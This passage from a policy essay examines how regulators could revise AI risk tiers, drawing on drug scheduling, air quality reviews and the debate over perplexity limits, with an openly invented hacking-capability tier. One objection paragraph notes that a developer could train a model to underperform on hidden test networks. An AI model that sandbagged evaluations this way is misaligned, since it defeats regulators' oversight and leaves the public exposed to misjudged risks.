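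A larger trial could settle the question. Because so few participants succeeded, it would need roughly 1,200 people to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, about eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The team had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but fewer did, so its trial was much less sensitive than planned.

The trial also left out parts of the real danger, since participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. On the other hand, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who are better at using AI might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of their funders, but the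 funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The case for a lower tier is weaker still for newer models. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A trial of Opus 4 can't show that Opus 5.5, which Anthropic assessed a year after the participants finished, gives novices no significant help. The trial does give companies a reason to trust written biology tests less, because models that outperformed experts on such tests gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than debating the old result.

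### Choosing a measure

In late 2026 developers began to argue over a tier that doesn't exist yet. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure on 30 November. Each capability limit would apply until developers could show adequate safeguards. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

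Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the correct token a 50 percent chance has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text.

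Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to pass a limit until they can monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

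Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects gains from more efficient training methods. It has remained useful while many tests of ability have become too easy.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. A limit on the first stage would therefore push companies to do more of the second.

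OpenAI's models support the first part of this objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had set a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023, they could have made most of the progress of those years without reaching it.

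*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI testing group METR, calculates that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A perplexity limit would have been too loose for three years, and models might now reach it very quickly. The acceleration could be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured it on a small sample of text from its own code.

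Comparing companies is harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −140 for both. One company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 200:

140 ÷ 100 = 1.4

140 ÷ 200 = 0.7

The second model appears far ahead only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Anthropic therefore has both a commercial and a technical reason to object to the measure. Developers could fix this problem by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text. Reinforcement learning would still need a separate measure, which Pachocki's proposal allows for because he wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

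Pachocki offered the range of 0.68 to 0.7 as a forecast, not a limit, but it is the first figure anyone has put forward, and the anchoring experiments suggest it could influence any eventual limit. The unit may last longer than any number, as it did for computer exports, where American officials kept raising the limit but were slow to replace the unit, MTOPS.

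## Ways to build AI tiers that can be revised

When legislators create a tier, they can also decide how it will be revised. Most of the methods they could use for AI already exist in other fields of regulation, and some have decades of results.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves. A programme counted as "planned adaptation" only if the government had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and also worked to gather new evidence for that review. Of the 32 initiatives they found, five qualified, covering air quality standards, aircraft safety, drugs already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. They excluded more than half of the 32 because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the initiatives made no substantive changes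 to rules. Others changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing the rules.

No agency had pushed enthusiastically for such a programme, and outsiders had generally imposed the ones that existed. So a legislature that wants an AI regulator to revise its tiers should probably write the method into law.

### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a tier on a set date unless someone renews it. This helps when a tier lasts because changing it is slow or because officials fear being blamed for acting, since the tier now ends if they do nothing. It does little to reduce anchoring, because the people who vote on renewal still know the current tier.

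Expiration dates in laws have a mixed record. Congress let its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire after ten years. But when 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 came up for renewal, it made 14 of them permanent. Starting with Colorado in 1976, about three dozen states passed "sunset" laws that close government agencies unless legislators renew them. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Most of the agencies may have deserved to survive, so frequent renewal doesn't prove that the expiration dates failed.

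The emergency order on fentanyl-related substances is a closer test, because it created a temporary risk tier. Traffickers had been slightly altering the fentanyl molecule to make drugs that were not listed in any schedule. On 6 February 2018 the DEA put the whole class in Schedule I for two years, defining it by five kinds of chemical change to fentanyl.

Temporary control had worked as intended for single drugs. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) gives the example of TFMPP, which sellers had mixed with another drug and promoted as an alternative to ecstasy. The DEA temporarily put it in Schedule I in September 2002 and removed it in March 2004, after the health department evaluated it and didn't recommend control. The DEA had also removed two relatives of fentanyl in 1986. But by 2021 it had never removed a permanently scheduled drug from Schedule I for low abuse potential.

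The fentanyl class was far too large for the same approach. The DEA waited until April 2019 to ask for evaluations of individual substances, and it asked for an evaluation of the whole class in February 2020, the month the order was due to end. The health department had finished 15 individual evaluations by March 2021 and doubted that it could ever evaluate the class. Congress extended the order to May 2021 and then several more times, the last time to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Before that date, Congress made the control permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

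The expiry dates made Congress vote on the order, which doesn't happen with most tiers. But its main choices were to renew the order or let controls lapse on thousands of untested chemicals. Prosecutors could still have charged people under an older law on drugs similar to controlled ones, but they would have had to prove the similarity in each case. Politicians also had a reason to renew the order, since few would want to explain a death from a drug they had allowed out of Schedule I.

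Schedule I may well be right for most of the class. All 15 substances that the health department evaluated had a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. But the DEA had found these drugs through forensic laboratories, so they were probably more dangerous than a random sample. Also, 31 relatives of fentanyl would have fitted the definition of the class if the DEA had not scheduled them by name. Five of them (16 percent), including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, were in Schedule II because they had medical uses.

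The evidence that the order reduced trafficking is weaker than it looks. In 2016 and 2017, forensic laboratories filed 7,058 reports of fentanyl relatives not yet scheduled by name. In the next two years they filed 787, a fall of 89 percent. But the later count leaves out 5,065 reports on 11 drugs that the DEA had scheduled by name shortly before the order. With those included, the total is 5,852 and the fall is 17 percent. GAO did not try to establish what caused the change.

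In 2019 a group of federal agencies proposed a quick way to remove any substance that proved harmless from the class. The health department would assess four factors instead of the usual eight. The DEA would then have 90 days to act if the substance had no abuse potential, or 180 days if it had a low one. CRS's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that several rival bills included a quick procedure like this, but the law that passed, which removed the expiry date, did not.

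Temporary rules that loosen controls can last too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the DEA let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they had never met in person. By 2026, many patients and doctors had come to rely on this permission. That year, the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* created a permanent system that starts in January 2027 and kept the temporary permission until August 2027.

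An expiry clause for an AI tier should cover few enough products that they can all be evaluated before the tier expires, and the law should order the evaluation on the first day. The Drug Enforcement Administration will soon provide a fairer test of such a clause. In August 2026 it put three relatives of 7-OH in Schedule I until 26 August 2028, and three substances are few enough to study in two years.

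### Reviews that must end in a decision

With a scheduled review, the tier stays in force, but officials must re-examine it by a set date. This helps with products that nobody has a reason to petition about, such as an obsolete medical device or a loosely regulated chatbot.

McCray and colleagues considered the air quality reviews the most developed example. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summarise the research on a pollutant, outside scientists check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. The EPA often missed its five-year deadline, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

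The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. The agency first regulated the total weight of particles in the air, then only particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smallest ones most strongly to illness. Export officials were much slower to replace MTOPS. One difference is that Congress paid for ten years of research on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews.

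Without an enforceable deadline, scheduled reviews may never happen. Six of the 32 initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Reviews also depend on money. Scientists updated the nutrition standards for people about every five years until the programme lost its core funding in 1995. After that, they updated them only when several sponsors could be found.

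Officials can also complete a review on time without deciding anything. Critics might say the European Commission did this in its first report on its high-risk list. A law can reduce this risk by requiring officials to decide whether to keep, raise or lower the tier, and to give reasons that a court can examine.

### Triggers tied to incidents and tests

Even a yearly review is slow for models that companies replace within months. A trigger starts a review after a specific event, such as a serious accident or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities. Triggers are most useful when changes in the technology have made a tier out of date.

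American aviation has for decades kept accident investigation separate from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The board has made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80 percent of them.

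But air crashes are hard to miss. A drug's side effects are much easier to overlook, and to report one, a doctor has to suspect the drug, doubt the decision to prescribe it and take the time to file a report. Harm from AI is often similar. A rule that triggers a review after ten reports would therefore penalize a company that makes reporting easy. If its customers report one incident in five and another company's customers report one in fifty, it would face a review after about 50 incidents and the other company after about 500.

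Tests avoid that problem but produce false alarms. If regulators test a harmless model every three months, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding it dangerous, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A single result should therefore start a review or a temporary move, and not settle the tier for good.

### Criteria in law, assignments by an agency

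A legislature can define what belongs in a tier and let an agency decide which products meet the definition. This prevents the delay that satellite makers faced when only Congress could reclassify their products. The same approach has kept most drug scheduling decisions out of Congress. The Congressional Research Service found only seven laws since 1970 that directly amended the drug schedules, several of them minor, and two more that ordered the attorney general to schedule particular drugs.

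The division fails if the criteria are as vague as the "potential for abuse" test that Bureaucracy Times described. Legislators can also ignore their own criteria, as Congress did with the fentanyl class. GAO pointed out that when Congress schedules a substance itself, the substance may get its first scientific evaluation only after someone proposes removing it.

### Approving changes in advance

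A manufacturer may want to retrain the AI software in a medical device many times, and each significant change would normally need a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later.

In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and why the device will remain safe and effective. For example, a company that sells software for finding bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans. If it does, the company can release it without asking again, but otherwise the company can't use the plan to release it.

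This saves time only for changes that somebody foresaw, and it doesn't move a device to another class. The system is also too new for anyone to know whether approved plans will let harmful changes through.

Regulators could extend the idea to the tiers themselves by agreeing with a developer, before any tests, on which results would move a model up or down. Neither side would know yet which rule would favor it. It would also be harder to blame an official personally for applying a rule that both sides had agreed to.

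### Petitions with deadlines

A petition lets people outside the agency put a neglected tier on its agenda. Since 1946, federal law has let interested people ask an agency to change a rule, and it requires the agency to explain a refusal. But the answers can be slow. GAO cites a calculation by the plaintiffs in a marijuana lawsuit that decisions on drug petitions took about nine years on average. In a separate report on psilocybin, GAO recommended that the DEA set time limits for answering requests for religious exemptions.

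A deadline works better if something happens when officials miss it. In 2000 Congress ordered the attorney general to schedule GHB, a sedative, and said the drug would count as scheduled if the attorney general missed the deadline. The same method could move a product to a lower tier when officials don't act in time.

However, an understaffed agency may refuse petitions just to meet the deadline. Petitions also favour companies over the public, for the reason Olson gave, so a regulator that relied only on petitions would mostly hear about tiers that are too strict.

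### Research in every tier

If scientists can study a product in any tier, its restrictions are less likely to block the evidence needed to change them. The DEA approved all 28 scientists who applied to study fentanyl-related substances in the first two years of the class ban, typically in about two months. It later cited its 36 registered researchers as a sign that the ban had a "minimal effect on research". But neither figure includes scientists who never applied. Getting every approval for research on a Schedule I drug, including those from the state and the university, could take more than a year, and one scientist told GAO that a small institution couldn't manage the process.

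The 2025 law eased the formal rules for research. Scientists who already have a licence for Schedule I or II drugs can begin many new studies 30 days after notifying the government. Those without one should get an answer within 45 days. If a drug is added to Schedule I, scientists already licensed for Schedule I research can continue studying it, provided they apply within 90 days.

The government was supposed to issue rules for the HALT Fentanyl Act's research provisions by January 2026. SSDP's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026), by a student group that opposed the class ban but lobbied for those provisions, reports that the government still hadn't done so in July. Some members had tried to use the new process and got no help. A right to do research should therefore take effect on a fixed date, whether or not an agency has written its rules.

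For AI, outside researchers would need access to the restricted model, sometimes with its safety filters off. The developer would also have to agree not to ban or sue them for trying to make the model misbehave.

### Making developers produce evidence

A regulator can also require the developer to pay for studies. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the company that profits from the product and usually knows most about it.

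After the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2006 that the FDA review every new drug after five years on the market. A partnership between government and industry would arrange funding for the studies. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a more ambitious version called adaptive licensing. Regulators approve a drug earlier but limit it to the patients with the most to gain. They then track those patients through registries and health records and revise the licence as results come in. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) discusses similar ideas for self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

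Early patients bear the risk of a drug that regulators know less about. Once patients depend on it, officials may find it hard to withdraw. A developer can choose studies likely to make its product look good, so the regulator should choose the tests and see all the results. Small developers may need help paying for the tests, or only large companies will be able to move a product out of a strict tier.

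### A separate scientific body

All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Officials who wrote a rule may not want to learn that it was a mistake. Congress made the safety board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics said the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House had resisted the board's advice.

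Congress had a similar idea for drugs. Marks quotes a member who said in 1970 that binding the attorney general to the health department's recommendations would balance the interests of science and law enforcement.

But a scientific body can delay a revision. The DEA couldn't schedule the fentanyl class permanently without a health evaluation, and the health department couldn't finish one, so Congress bypassed both. An AI law should specify what happens if the scientists can't give an answer in time. It should also leave the final decision to someone accountable, because tests can't determine how much risk the public should accept.

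### A worked tier

The methods above can make up for one another's weaknesses when combined. The example below is a tier for AI models that make hacking easy. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entry criterion, set by the legislature | The model gives people without security training a substantial chance of breaking into an ordinary company's network |
| Measure, set by the agency | With its safety filters off, the model breaks into at least 10 of 50 secret test networks |
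| Duties | The developer checks who its customers are, watches for attacks and protects the model from theft |
| Evidence required | The developer pays for tests by a public institute before release and every three months afterwards, reports attacks, and gives approved researchers access |
| Review interval | Six months for each model and one year for the measure |
| Upward trigger | A score of 10 or more, or two confirmed attacks by untrained people who relied on the model |
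| Downward trigger | Two scores below 10 in a row, three months apart |
| Who decides | The institute publishes a finding within 30 days of a trigger. The agency decides within another 30 days and gives its reasons |
| If there is no decision | The institute's finding takes effect. If the institute has made no finding, the model's latest score decides its tier |

After an upward trigger, the stricter duties apply immediately while the institute and the agency do their work. The last row matters most because it means an item's tier follows the latest evidence even if officials do nothing. In most of the older systems, the item would stay where it is.

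The trigger for moving a model to a lower tier does not depend on how many attacks have occurred. If the current tier's safeguards work, there may be few attacks even when the model is dangerous, so a low number of attacks is poor evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary.

The test itself will sometimes be wrong. A model that can break into 12 percent of networks like these has about a 7 percent chance of scoring 10 or more. One that can break into 25 percent has about a 16 percent chance of scoring below 10. The chance that it does so twice in a row is only

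0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03

if the two tests are independent. Repeating the tests over a model's life gives more chances for both kinds of mistake.

### Two invented models

Before release, Model A breaks into 6 of the 50 networks, so it starts outside the tier. Four months later, someone publishes a free program that divides an attack among many copies of the model. Two people with no security training use the program to attack a hospital and a school district. The stricter duties begin once the institute confirms both attacks.

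The institute retests Model A with the new program, and the model breaks into 17 networks. The developer argues that the program is the real danger. The institute then runs the same program with an older model, which breaks into only 5. This suggests that Model A accounts for much of the result, and the agency confirms the stricter tier on day 50.

The move was quick, but it came only after two attacks. It would have achieved much less if the developer had published the model's weights, because people could have kept running their own copies without the safeguards.

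Model B breaks into 13 networks before release and goes straight into the tier. Companies that want to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems have to wait for the developer to check their identity. Software makers then fix a flaw that made 6 of the 13 break-ins possible. Once ordinary companies have installed the fix, the institute updates its test networks to match.

Three months after release, Model B scores 7, and at six months it scores 8. The institute finds that it no longer meets the criterion. A rival whose own model is still in the tier objects. The agency is short of staff and makes no decision, so Model B leaves the tier 60 days after its second low score, about eight months after release.

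By then the developer may be about to replace Model B, so the main benefit may be that the next model gets its own test instead of inheriting Model B's tier.

### Whether moves up and down need equal proof

The best argument for requiring the same evidence to raise a tier as to lower it is that a wrong tier does harm in either direction. If a hospital can't use Model B to find weaknesses in its own systems, and criminals then exploit them, its patients suffer as much as Model A's victims do. Requiring more evidence for one direction also lets an item's first tier influence its later ones, even if that tier was a guess. The EU's different tests for adding and removing high-risk uses have this effect.

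The best case for unequal proof is that some mistakes cost far more than others and are harder to reverse. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model in the lighter tier would cost $900 million, while putting a harmless one in the stricter tier would cost $100 million. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the stricter tier is better when

p × 900 > (1 − p) × 100

which means whenever p is above 0.1. An 11 percent chance of danger is enough to tighten the rules, but to loosen them officials must be more than 90 percent sure that the model is harmless.

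These positions differ less than they appear to. The calculation requires much stronger evidence for loosening than for tightening, but its 10 percent threshold is the same whichever tier the model is in now. Officials can set a low threshold because the dangers are unequal, without favoring the current tier. The burden of switching justifies only a limited preference for keeping a model where it is.

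The tier in the worked example uses the same score for entry and exit, but a model enters after one high score and leaves only after two low ones. A developer could fairly complain that one unlucky test keeps it under the stricter duties for at least three months. That seems acceptable for a tier that mainly requires checks on customers, but it would be much harder to defend if the tier banned the model.

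### Objections

Every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. Hasse reported that marijuana's opponents used the 2026 audit of drug scheduling to get the hearing paused. McCray and colleagues were surprised that neither industry nor its critics usually campaign for regular reviews. They suggested that companies would accept a poor rule if it stayed the same, and that public-interest groups expect companies to outspend them each time a rule is reopened.

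The example tier reduces the number of arguments about individual models because test scores trigger most reviews. Lobbyists would concentrate on the yearly review of the measure, since raising the entry score from 10 to 15 could exempt many models at once. That review needs to include public-interest groups with enough money to hire their own experts.

Developers may also try to cheat on the test. Nvidia lowered the specifications of its chips to get under export limits, and a developer could train a model to do badly at anything resembling the test networks. Keeping the networks secret and changing them often would help. Letting the agency act on other evidence when a low score looks suspicious would also help, but it would give officials more discretion and make the rule less predictable.

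Regular revision could also end up only loosening the rules, even if officials judged every case correctly. Suppose ten models are in a tier that is too strict and ten are in one that is too lax. If developers petition about the first ten and nobody petitions about the others, officials will move ten models down and none up. The institute's regular tests are meant to prevent this by covering models whose developers would prefer no review. The air quality standards moved in both directions under scheduled reviews, which suggests that loosening isn't inevitable. The recombinant DNA rules mostly loosened, but the evidence of safety had grown too.

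Finally, businesses need to know which rules they will face. Frequent revision discourages investment and may make a rule harder to enforce, because everyone expects it to change. Long notice periods for changes to the measure would help, as would testing a model well before its release date. Even a tier that formally stays the same for years may offer little certainty if officials can act without warning, as they did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.
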